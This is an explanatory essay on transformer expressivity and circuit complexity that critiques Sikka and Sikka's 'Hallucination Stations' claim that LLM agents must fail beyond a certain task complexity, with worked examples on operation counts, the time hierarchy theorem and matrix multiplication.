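# The Sikkas' claimed limit on LLM agents, and what theory says transformers can compute

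## How a transformer computes, and how theorists measure its power

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Nearly all LLMs today use a neural network design called the transformer. An LLM agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's text and feeds back the results. In July 2025, Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued in their paper "Hallucination Stations" that LLMs and LLM agents must fail at tasks beyond a certain computational complexity. Whether this is true depends on what transformers can compute. Theorists have studied that question since about 2019 using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

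### From a prompt to the next token

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens, so the input length N is 5. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies every vector by each of three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "is", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position j (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The result is a score s_j. Softmax then turns the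 scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by dividing each exp(s_j) by the sum of exp(s) over all positions. The layer averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the old vector. If "France" scored high, the vector at "is" now carries some information about France. Real layers run several of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel.

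The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to the vector it started with. The next layer repeats the whole procedure with its own weights.

In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so after the last layer only the vector at "is" can contain information from the entire prompt. The network uses that vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, say "Paris". One run of the network over all the tokens so far is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The software then appends "Paris" and runs the six tokens through the same layers, with the same weights, to produce a seventh. This process is called autoregressive generation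 because each output becomes part of the next input. In a chain of thought, the model uses the same loop to generate intermediate tokens, which become part of its input, before it answers. Each token, or step, takes one forward pass.

Attention compares positions in pairs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the context length, as Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) note in *Let Me Think!*. The number of layers stays the same, so a hundred-layer network applies a hundred layers whether its input is five tokens or five hundred pages. A longer input adds operations that can run in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of operations that must wait for one another (if a weighted average counts as one operation). A transformer whose number of layers doesn't depend on the length of its input is called a fixed-depth transformer, and much of the theory concerns what such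 a transformer can't compute as its input grows.

### The cost of a method and the cost of a problem

Theorists use big-O notation to describe how fast a quantity, such as the number of operations, grows with the size of the task, n. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. A method that takes 3n² + 50n operations is O(n²), because the total is at most 4n² from n = 50 onwards. The same method is also O(n³), since the notation states only an upper bound. Theorists write Ω for a lower bound and Θ for both at once.

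Even an exact count of the operations one method uses gives only an upper bound on how many the problem requires, because somebody may find a better method. A lower bound has to hold for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. For example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal of n samples into its frequencies, takes about n² operations when computed straight from the definition. The fast Fourier transform cut this to O(n log n) in the 1960s, and that stood until October 2026, when OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that were very slightly faster. In November, OpenAI showed that a circuit of linear gates can compute the transform with roughly n·√(log n) gates, and proved that no such circuit can do it with fewer. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by the lower bound than by the faster method.

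### Classes of time and memory

A complexity class is a set of problems, by convention yes-or-no questions, that some machine can solve within a stated limit. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can answer in a number of steps polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or 5n⁴. NP contains those for which a polynomial-time program can check a proposed solution. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Every problem in P is also in NP, and whether the two classes are equal is an open question.

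Two further classes limit memory instead of time. A machine for L (logarithmic space) can reread its input freely but has only about log n bits of working memory for an input of n symbols. That is enough for a fixed number of counters or pointers, since a pointer into an input of a million symbols takes 20 bits. NL also lets the machine guess, and the machine answers yes if any sequence of guesses succeeds. The standard NL problem is to decide whether one place can be reached from another along one-way streets. The machine guesses one street at a time and stores only its current location and the number of moves made. Both classes lie inside P because a machine with so little memory has only polynomially many distinct states.

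### Circuits: size and depth

Running time on an ordinary computer is an awkward measure for a network that does thousands of things at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta say this is why theorists now prefer to measure transformers against circuits, which are also layered, parallel computations of bounded depth.

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Size measures total work, and depth measures how long the computation takes when gates run in parallel. Checking whether any of a million bits is 1 takes 999,999 two-input OR gates, but arranging them as a tree keeps the depth to 20. If a gate may take any number of inputs, a single OR gate is enough, and the depth is 1. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs,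 so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length, and require that a simple program can generate the whole family.

AC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth, polynomial size, NOT gates, and AND and OR gates of unlimited fan-in (number of inputs). TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. For example, such a gate outputs 1 on the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

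Adding majority gates to AC0 provably increases what it can compute. In 1984 Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, that is, whether the number of 1s is odd. Circuits with majority gates can compute it as follows. A majority gate padded with constant inputs tests whether there are at least k 1s. Combining "at least k" with "not at least k + 1" tests for exactly k, and a final OR gate over the odd values of k gives parity. This circuit has constant depth and only a few gates for each input bit. AC0 therefore cannot compute majority, because if it could, it could also compute parity. TC0 also contains integer multiplication, division and sorting, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*.

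The classes form a chain, AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P, in which each contains the one before.

| Class | What has to solve the problem | Example | Proved larger than the class before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR, NOT | Is any bit 1? | – |
| TC0 | The same with majority gates | Are most bits 1? | Yes |
| L | A machine with about log n bits of memory | Are two points in a network of two-way streets connected? | Open |
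| NL | The same machine with guessing | Does a route of one-way streets lead from one point to another? | Open |
| P | A machine that runs for polynomially many steps | What does a given circuit output on given inputs? | Open |

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. *Applicative theories can count* (2026) describes the parity result as one of the very few separations in circuit complexity. No one has proved that TC0 differs from P, so constant depth might be enough for every polynomial-time computation, though hardly anyone believes this. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not rule it out, because that proof would not separate the classes within P.

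The AI proofs of autumn 2026 have not changed the picture so far. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses OpenAI's October results, including a proof that coin flips add no power to logarithmic-space computation. The proof shows that L equals its randomized version, but it does not separate L from its neighbouring classes. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow argued in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. He does not expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime, but Aaronson, after the same week of results, feels that a proof is not far off.

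### What the theorists idealise

The transformer of the theorems differs from the one in a data centre in a few ways that affect the results.

The theoretical transformer's input has no maximum length, whereas real models have a limited context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. The complexity classes are meaningful only with this idealisation, because a sufficiently large lookup table can solve any problem for inputs up to a fixed length. The idealisation also limits what the theorems imply in practice. Even if no fixed-depth transformer can solve a problem at every length, a large one may still solve it at every length a user will try.

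A transformer's theoretical power also depends on its numerical precision. If the network stores each number in a constant number of bits, it cannot spread attention evenly over arbitrarily long inputs, because the weight on each of N tokens is 1/N, which rounds to zero when N is large enough. The model's power then drops to AC0. Exact real numbers can raise its power significantly, but most theorists consider them unrealistic. Theorists usually compromise by letting the number of bits grow in proportion to log N, which is about 20 for a million tokens. This is enough precision to distinguish positions and to count the tokens that have some property.

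Many proofs also replace softmax with something simpler. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one position with the highest score, and averaged hard attention divides it equally among all positions that tie for the highest. With scores of 2, 5, 5 and 1, the unique version picks one of the two fives and the averaged version gives each of them half. Softmax gives each five about 48% and divides the rest between the other two positions. Only softmax is widely used, but it can imitate most forms of hard attention, so a construction with hard attention often works in real models too. A limit proved for hard attention does not necessarily apply to them. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that many formal models omit, can also change the results drastically, depending on how the theorist models it.

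### What no weights, some weights and trained weights can do

The expressivity of a network is what it could compute with suitable weights, whether or not training would find them. Results about expressivity come in two kinds, and the majority function illustrates both.

In one pass, a fixed-depth transformer with unique hard attention can compute only functions in AC0. Majority is outside AC0, so no choice of weights will make such a transformer compute it for every input length. Theorists call AC0 an upper bound on the model's power, which is easy to confuse with a big-O upper bound on the time or memory an algorithm uses. For softmax attention with logarithmic precision, the one-pass upper bound is TC0.

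A construction instead gives weights that work, which proves that a transformer can do the task. With averaged or softmax attention, setting all queries to zero makes every score equal, so the last position receives the plain average of the values. If the value is 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, that average is the fraction of 1s in the input. The rest of the network only has to compare it with one half to decide whether most of the inputs are 1s, so one layer is enough.

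Neither kind of result shows which weights gradient descent, the standard training procedure, will find. Huang and colleagues study this for a one-layer transformer that can write out intermediate steps. Its task is state tracking, which means reporting the final state given a starting state and a list of moves. In one version the moves turn a dial with six positions; in another they shuffle five objects. After training on short lists, the network solved much longer lists of turns, but it could handle lists of shuffles only a constant factor longer than those it had trained on. Huang and colleagues did find weights that handle long shuffles by repeatedly training the network on its own solutions, doubling the length at each stage. The failure of the first training run was therefore not evidence of a limit on expressivity. Conversely, a construction with hand-picked weights doesn't show that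 any trained model has those weights.

### Results that depend on a conjecture

The majority result for unique hard attention is unconditional, meaning that it relies only on proved theorems. Most limits on more realistic transformers are conditional. Theorists show that the transformer is inside TC0, choose a problem that is believed but not proved to be outside TC0, and conclude that the transformer cannot solve it.

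Mirtaheri and colleagues state such a theorem and make its assumption explicit. A network of points falls into two separate pieces, and the task is to say which of two given points is connected to a third. A transformer can solve this with one chain of thought of polynomial length. If TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is hardly more accurate than a coin flip on large networks. Only the second result needs the assumption, because the first is proved by construction. Other papers assume that TC0 does not contain NL, or that it differs from NC1. NC1 lies between TC0 and L, and is the class of problems solvable by circuits with logarithmic depth and gates of bounded fan-in.

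Removing the assumptions would be hard. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that proving limits on transformers without masking, in which every position can draw on every other, would also prove new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that existing techniques cannot handle. They say this would be a technical breakthrough. The conjectures have wide support, so there is good reason to work with them, but widely supported conjectures have been wrong before. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, and in November 2026 it turned out to be 9/4.

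## The Sikkas' theorem and its proof

Varin Sikka and his father, Vishal Sikka, posted *Hallucination Stations* on 10 July 2025, with a second version the next day and a third on 15 July. Varin was at Stanford University and Vishal at the company Vianai Systems. The paper is six pages long, and they planned to submit it to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Few people noticed it until January 2026, when Wired ran an article about it and other outlets took up the story. Vishal Sikka told Wired about agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." Frank Landymore wrote in the Futurism article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and that Vishal Sikka was once chief technology officer of the software company SAP and had studied under John McCarthy, a founder of AI research.

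Landymore's headline is stronger than the paper, which concerns only tasks beyond a certain complexity. He adds that this level is "pretty low".

### The argument

Sikka and Sikka estimate that, because of attention, an LLM performs about N²·d arithmetic operations to produce one token, where N is the number of input tokens and d is the length of the vector representing each one. This number depends on the prompt's length and not on its content, so a request to explain renewable energy and an algebra puzzle take the same number of operations if both have 17 tokens. Since nobody can finish a task in fewer operations than it requires, they conclude that an LLM cannot correctly carry out a task that requires more than N²·d operations.

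According to Theorem 1, any LLM or LLM-based agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt of length N that contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher, where n < N". The proof is two sentences long. The Sikkas first cite the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, to establish that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one. They then conclude that LLMs will fail at every task that requires more than N²·d time. In a corollary, they claim that for some tasks, no LLM can verify the results, because verification also takes more than N²·d operations.

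Their examples include listing every string of a given length, multiplying matrices, confirming that a travelling salesperson's route is the shortest, finding shortest paths in a network, joining database tables, simulating fluids, scheduling airline crews and verifying software. The 25 references include Hartmanis and Stearns's paper and a 2023 paper on the cost of attention, but none of the work on transformers and circuit complexity, although that work was already several years old.

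### What the time hierarchy theorem gives

In its modern form, the theorem is about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which have a finite program and an unlimited tape to write on. Let f and g be time limits that a machine can compute quickly enough to use as timers. If f(n)·log f(n) grows strictly more slowly than g(n), then there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine can solve in O(g(n)) steps but no machine can solve in O(f(n)) steps.

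The proof constructs such a problem. It uses a program D whose input is the text of another program M, followed by enough padding to bring the input to length n. D runs M on that same input, stops after g(n) steps, and returns the opposite of M's answer (or "no" if M has not finished). Suppose some program M* always agreed with D and needed only f(n) steps. When D is given the text of M* with enough padding, its run of M* finishes within the g(n)-step limit, so D returns the opposite of M*'s answer. This contradicts the assumption that the two always agree, so no such M* exists. The logarithm in the condition accounts for the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.

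The Sikkas state the theorem more loosely, requiring only that the larger time limit be "asymptotically larger" than the smaller one and leaving out the condition about timers. That condition is necessary in general, because for some time limits f, every problem that can be solved in 2^f steps can also be solved in f steps. But this looseness doesn't matter here, because n² and n³ both meet the condition and n²·log n grows more slowly than n³.

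The theorem establishes only that a harder problem exists. The problem in the proof is artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish whether any familiar task is equally hard, which would take a separate lower bound for that task. The Sikkas give no such bound for their examples, and a cubic lower bound for matrix multiplication is impossible, because in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose number of operations grows more slowly than n³.

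The second sentence of their proof uses the hierarchy theorem only to show that some tasks require more than N²·d operations, which few people would doubt. A machine that performs at most N²·d operations cannot complete such a task. The argument therefore depends on the claim that N²·d limits all the computation an LLM does before it has finished answering.

### One pass and a whole answer

The Sikkas' proof counts only the N²·d operations of one forward pass, which yields one token. As they themselves describe, an LLM feeds each generated token back into its input, so a reply of T tokens takes T passes, over an input that gets longer each time. By their own count, a model that answers an N-token prompt with N tokens performs at least N × N²·d = N³·d operations. That is more than n³ for every n smaller than N, so a reply as long as the prompt already has enough operations for a cubic task.

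In practice the total is lower, because most software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Attention over the whole exchange then takes about (N + T)²·d operations. The conclusion still holds, but the model needs a longer reply to reach N³·d operations: about N^1.5 tokens, which is 1,000 tokens for a prompt of 100.

The two calculations remove the Sikkas' reason for thinking that a transformer can't do a particular task, but don't prove that it can. To prove that it can, someone has to find weights that work, as in the construction for majority.

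Hillel Wayne, who writes about software, raised this objection as hwayne in a Lobsters thread on *Hallucination Stations*. He compared the proof to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a constant amount of work per clock cycle. Sorting a million items takes about 18.5 million pairwise comparisons in the worst case. A processor that makes one comparison per cycle would need at least that many cycles, which take well under a second on a modern chip. A limit on the work per step sets a minimum number of steps, and it rules out a task only if the number of steps is also limited.

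Wayne then claims that with enough predictions an LLM can solve any decidable problem, that is, any problem some program answers correctly on every input. This is too strong for a model on its own because, unlike a processor sorting a long list, a transformer can store intermediate results only in its context. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed finite precision cannot reproduce certain Turing machines on inputs of every length, including machines that do arithmetic. They also prove that for any Turing machine, some agent with a memory module computes the same thing. Wayne's claim therefore holds, in theory, for the agents that Theorem 1 expressly includes.

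The Sikkas could repair the proof by limiting the length of the reply. If a model may write at most N² tokens, for example, its total work is polynomial in N, and the hierarchy theorem does supply a problem that it cannot solve. Near the end of the paper, the Sikkas suggest a similar argument, in which a prompt demands more operations than the particular model performs in its response. This version takes account of the whole response, but it applies equally to any computer that runs for only a fixed time. The Sikkas don't believe that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, escape the limit, but they leave the rigorous analysis to later work.

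### The missing comparison between n and N

Theorem 1 has another problem, even if the model must answer in a single pass. It covers tasks of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, but such tasks do not necessarily need more than N²·d operations.

Part of the problem is that the theorem uses big-O notation, which gives only an upper bound. Checking whether any of n bits is 1 therefore also has complexity O(n³), and one pass can easily do that. The Sikkas evidently mean a lower bound, Ω(n³), so we will assume that the task requires n³ operations.

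If n = 100, the prompt has N = 200 tokens and the vectors have length d = 3,072, the conditions of the theorem hold. But the task requires only 1,000,000 operations, less than a hundredth of the roughly 123 million (N²·d) that the Sikkas allow for one pass. When n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only if N is larger than d, because N³ must then exceed N²·d as well. For a model with this d, the prompt must therefore have at least 3,073 tokens. If the prompt always has 2n tokens, the task exceeds the allowance once n passes 4d, or 12,288, when the prompt has more than 24,000 tokens. If the prompt has n^1.5 tokens or more, as it does when it contains two n-by-n matrices, the task never exceeds the allowance.

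The words "or higher" also cover tasks that need exponentially many operations. That number quickly exceeds N²·d, so the comparison holds for these tasks, but only for one pass.

Web Directions' unsigned essay *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* quotes Theorem 1 differently from the third version, with a task of complexity O(N³) and the condition d < N. Those conditions would fix the arithmetic, since N³ is larger than N²·d whenever N is larger than d, but they would not fix the problem with replies of more than one token.

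The word "unavoidably" in Theorem 1 is also unjustified, because the theorem is about the response to a given prompt, and complexity is a property of a problem with infinitely many instances. A lower bound on running time implies that a method which is too fast must fail on some inputs, but not that it fails on any particular one. For example, a model that answers yes to every yes-or-no question will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly split.

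### The operation count for Llama

The paper's only measurement is of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt the Sikkas gave it. They present this as an illustration of the N²·d formula, and it does confirm that the number of operations in a pass doesn't depend on the prompt's content. But the measured count is about 123,000 times larger than N²·d, which is 17² × 3,072 = 887,808. The value d = 3,072 comes from a configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from this one.

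Nearly all the operations come from multiplying each token's vector by the model's weight matrices, which hold most of its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters performs about 2·P·N operations on N tokens. Wiro, a company that hosts the model, gives its size as 3.21 billion parameters. For 17 tokens, that makes 2 × 3.21 billion × 17 = 109.14 billion operations, which is within 0.1% of the Sikkas' measurement.

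Attention adds little on a prompt this short. For each pair of positions, a layer performs about 2d operations to compute the scores and another 2d to average the values, which makes 4·N²·d per layer and 112·N²·d for the model's 28 layers. With 17 tokens, this is about 99 million operations, less than a thousandth of the total. But attention's operation count grows with the square of N, while the number of operations that use the weights grows in proportion to N.

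| Tokens in the prompt (N) | N²·d | Attention in all layers (112·N²·d) | Weights (2·P·N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.89 million | 99 million | 109 billion |
| 1,000 | 3.1 billion | 344 billion | 6.4 trillion |
| 18,700 | 1.1 trillion | 120 trillion | 120 trillion |
| 131,072 | 53 trillion | 5,900 trillion | 840 trillion |

Attention and the weights take equal amounts of computation at about 18,700 tokens, or at twice that length if the software skips the pairs of positions that the model isn't allowed to use. The last row is for the longest input in the configuration file, where attention takes seven times as much computation as the weights. So the Sikkas are right that attention eventually dominates as N grows and d stays fixed. They would need a second term for their formula to hold on short prompts too. The number of weights in a layer grows with d², so the total computation per layer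 is O(N²·d + N·d²).

This matters because the Sikkas use N²·d as a "correctness threshold". For a 17-token prompt, the threshold would be under a million operations, but the model performs more than a hundred billion. For most prompts that people write, the threshold greatly underestimates how much computation goes into a token. The extra operations don't necessarily make the model more capable, since most are multiplications by fixed matrices, which may not help with the task.

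With realistic operation counts, the Sikkas' intuition does lead to a correct statement. When the software stores keys and values, each further token requires about 6.4 billion operations for this model's weights, plus an amount for attention that rises with the length of the text. If a task requires ten trillion operations and the prompt is short, the model must therefore generate at least about 1,500 tokens. The same calculation gives a minimum number of tokens for any task whose required operations are known, but it does not identify a task that the model cannot do however many tokens it generates.

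### What remains true of a single pass

A version of the theorem is correct if it is limited to answers given in one pass. It applies to transformers whose weights stay fixed as the input length N grows and whose numerical precision grows in proportion to log N. If the position vectors are easy to compute, a Turing machine can carry out the forward pass in about N² steps, multiplied by some power of log N. N³ grows faster than this, so by the hierarchy theorem there is a yes-or-no problem that a Turing machine can solve in N³ steps but that no such transformer can solve in one pass at every input length. This result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions, unlike most of the limits based on TC0.

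The result is also weak, because the problem it supplies is like the one in the proof above, where one program runs another and contradicts it, and nobody needs an LLM for that. The limits based on TC0 apply to much easier tasks. An ordinary computer can follow a list of n shuffles of five objects in about n steps, a tiny fraction of the operations in one transformer pass. But the task is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, so a fixed-depth transformer very probably cannot do it in one pass for lists of every length. Counting operations cannot reveal this limit, because a pass has plenty of operations for the shuffles but performs most of them in parallel, and each shuffle has to act on the result of the one before.

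The corollary on checking holds in the same restricted form. If somebody claims that the answer to a yes-or-no problem is yes and offers no evidence, checking the claim is the same task as solving the problem. So a transformer cannot check some answers in one pass. Sikka and Sikka make a more general claim. They say that if one agent solves a problem of cubic complexity or higher, a second agent would in general need at least cubic time to validate the solution.

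hwayne objects that this confuses solving with verifying, and he is right. The 300 mutual friends on Facebook are a counterexample, since such a group is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find. The difficulty of checking depends on what the first agent hands over. A claim that no better solution exists, as in the Sikkas' example of the shortest route, can be much harder to check than a solution that carries its own evidence.

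### Other replies

Web Directions is more charitable to the Sikkas than Wayne is. Its essay accepts the theorem as true, describes it as a result about the forward pass, and blames journalists and bloggers for dropping the qualifications. It points out that working agents write notes to themselves, call solvers and run code, none of which the proof covers. The Sikkas could have proved the theorem that the essay describes, but the one they state refers to LLM-based agents, and their abstract says that LLMs are incapable of "agentic tasks beyond a certain complexity". Their paper made this overstatement six months before the headlines appeared.

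According to The Register's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, Amit Zavery of ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, said that the Sikkas' conclusions do not apply to its agents because they depend less on an LLM than the ones the Sikkas examined. Vishal Sikka told Wired that components built around an LLM can overcome its limitations, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that includes agents. But Zavery did not need to argue that ServiceNow's agents are different, because the proof fails even for an LLM with no other software around it, once it is allowed to write more than one token.

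### What counts as a hallucination

Most people would call an LLM's answer a hallucination if it was false and presented as fact. Sikka and Sikka begin with roughly this meaning, but later widen it to include any response to a task that exceeds the model's capacity, even if the response happens to "accidentally be correct".

The Sikkas need the wider definition of hallucination because their argument is about the procedure rather than the answer. If a prompt asks for the product of two large matrices and the model performs too few operations to compute it, the model hasn't multiplied the matrices, even if it prints the correct product. Under this definition, "unavoidably hallucinate" no longer means "give false answers", but a reader deciding whether to trust an agent's output cares mostly about whether the answers are correct.

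The definition also leaves unclear how to classify a model's refusal to answer. OpenAI researchers argued in September 2025 that hallucinations are not inevitable, because LLMs "can abstain when uncertain", though they also said that accuracy would never reach 100 percent. Landymore replies that hardly any popular chatbots abstain. He may be right about the products, but a theorem about what is unavoidable has to cover every possible model, including a useless one that answers every hard question with "I can't work this out" and so never states a falsehood.

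In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), which the Sikkas cite, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had already argued that LLMs cannot avoid hallucinating. Their argument uses computability theory, which studies what programs can compute given unlimited time. They assume that a computable function gives the correct answer to every prompt, and they count any output that differs from that answer as a hallucination. A refusal would therefore count as a hallucination unless the correct answer was a refusal.

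Their proof uses the same device as the hierarchy theorem. It numbers all the models in some family h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible prompts s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s reply, the correct answer to s₂ as something other than the replies of h₁ and h₂, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the prompt with its own number and on every later prompt. If a program can generate the list of models, a program can also compute these correct answers, so the function that every model in the family gets wrong is computable.

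This proof does not depend on running time, so Wayne's objection does not apply to it. A model that generates a million tokens of reasoning before it replies is still on the list. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the corollary that no LLM can eliminate all its hallucinations by internal means alone, and mentions chain-of-thought prompting as one of the methods that must be insufficient.

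The result's weakness is that it concerns a function constructed only to contradict the models. The proof does not establish that a model must be wrong about French geography or last year's sales figures. Web Directions remarks that by this definition a pocket calculator hallucinates too, since there are computable functions that it cannot compute. Xu and his co-authors limit their practical conclusion to LLMs that have learned only from pairs of inputs and outputs and that people use as general problem solvers. They say that their theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the correct answers in another way, for example from a database.

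Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible, and that the "innate" inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with LLMs in practice. Both positions can be true because a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never be wrong. Suppose half of all prompts are one token long, a quarter are two, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt longer than 30 tokens fails on infinitely many prompts, but users will see a failure only about once in a billion prompts. Real prompts are distributed very differently, and some of the tasks on the Sikkas' list, such as crew scheduling and software verification, are common. How often a model fails on them depends on which instances people submit and how many tokens the model may spend on each, and Theorem 1 includes neither.

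## Matrix multiplication and shortest paths: what one pass can do

The Sikkas give multiplying two matrices and finding the shortest paths between all the points of a network as examples of tasks too complex for an LLM. They treat both as cubic, meaning that the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix or network's size. But by their own count, one forward pass has more than enough operations for either task. The limit theorists have found concerns depth rather than the number of operations. It doesn't rule out multiplying matrices in one pass, but it very probably rules out a method that finds shortest paths in one pass for networks of every size.

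### Counting the operations

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B pairs every row of A with every column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the n products. There are n² such pairs, so the method takes n³ multiplications. Sikka and Sikka describe this method and say that an LLM cannot carry it out correctly when the matrices' dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary. They don't explain why vocabulary size would matter. A model can use several tokens to write a number that has no token of its own. Also, Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a matrix with that many rows and columns has about 16 billion entries, far too many for any context window.

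The prompt has to contain both n-by-n matrices, and each entry takes at least one token, so the prompt's length N is at least 2n² tokens. The Sikkas' threshold of N²·d operations is then at least 4n⁴·d, which is always more than the n³ multiplications the task takes, and the gap grows with n. For two 100-by-100 matrices and vectors of length d = 3,072, the threshold is at least 1.2 trillion operations, while the task takes a million multiplications. A short prompt could define the matrices by a formula instead, but the full product would still have n² entries, and the model would need at least one pass for each.

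Matrix multiplication can be done in fewer than n³ operations. In 1969 Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this within each block, and again within the smaller blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81. Researchers write ω for the smallest exponent that any such method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), decades of work had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371 by 2024, while the best lower bounds on the number of operations were still only constant multiples of n².

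OpenAI reached an exponent of 9/4 for complex numbers in October 2026, and other researchers soon extended the method to every field (a number system with the usual four operations). Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) appeared later that month and includes an explicit algorithm. Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he thought 2.25 might be optimal but never considered that anyone would prove it. OpenAI proved it on 24 November. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network becomes smaller than a separate lower bound allows, which is a contradiction.

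As Maier explains, the theorem also gives a bound for each size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 100 that is 15,812, compared with a million for the schoolbook method. The count grows more slowly when measured against the prompt length N, which is what N²·d depends on. With one token per entry, the schoolbook method takes about (N/2)^1.5 multiplications, and the optimal exponent of 9/4 corresponds to (N/2)^1.125, only slightly more than linear.

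The shortest-path example has the same problem. The Sikkas cite the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which starts with a table of the direct distances between n points. It takes the points one at a time and checks, for every pair, whether going through that point is shorter than the best route so far, which makes n³ checks in total. The table alone fills at least n² tokens, so N²·d is at least n⁴·d, which is again more than n³.

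Until October 2026, the Sikkas could have pointed out that most experts believed shortest paths to be essentially cubic, meaning that no algorithm takes O(n^(3−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A model at Anthropic then refuted this conjecture. Williams (2026) wrote up the model's proof with Josh Alman in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives an O(n^2.9995) algorithm for whole-number distances of reasonable size. The algorithm relies on a faster way to compute selected entries of the product of two long, thin matrices. The saving has no practical value, since for a million points n^2.9995 is less than 1% smaller than n³, but it shows that the problem doesn't require the cubic number of steps that the Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes.

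### Why one pass stays inside TC0

The first research on the depth limit studied attention that puts all its weight on the highest score. In 2020 Michael Hahn showed that fixed-depth transformers have trouble with periodic and hierarchical patterns, such as parity and nested brackets. In 2022 Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank placed transformers with unique hard attention inside AC0, and William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith placed the averaged version inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal extended the TC0 bound to softmax attention with logarithmic precision in 2023. In 2025 David Chiang proved a bound for uniform TC0, in which a simple program has to generate the circuits.

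Kolaitis and Sengupta sketch the basic argument, which is to replace each part of the network with a small circuit and then connect the circuits. Suppose the number of layers, the number of heads and the vector length d are constants, and the network stores each number in c·log₂ N bits for some constant c.

Most of the arithmetic in a layer multiplies, divides or adds two numbers at a time. Two numbers have 2c·log₂ N bits between them, and those bits can form only N^(2c) combinations, so a circuit can contain the complete table of answers. For each combination, one AND gate outputs 1 only when the input matches it. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate takes the outputs of the AND gates whose combinations make that bit 1. With 1,000 tokens and ten-bit numbers, the multiplication table has about a million rows. This would be an impractical way to build a multiplier, but the circuit's depth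 is constant and its size is polynomial in N. Similar tables give the exponentials in softmax and replace negative numbers with zero. A dot product of two vectors has only d terms, so a fixed number of these circuits can compute it.

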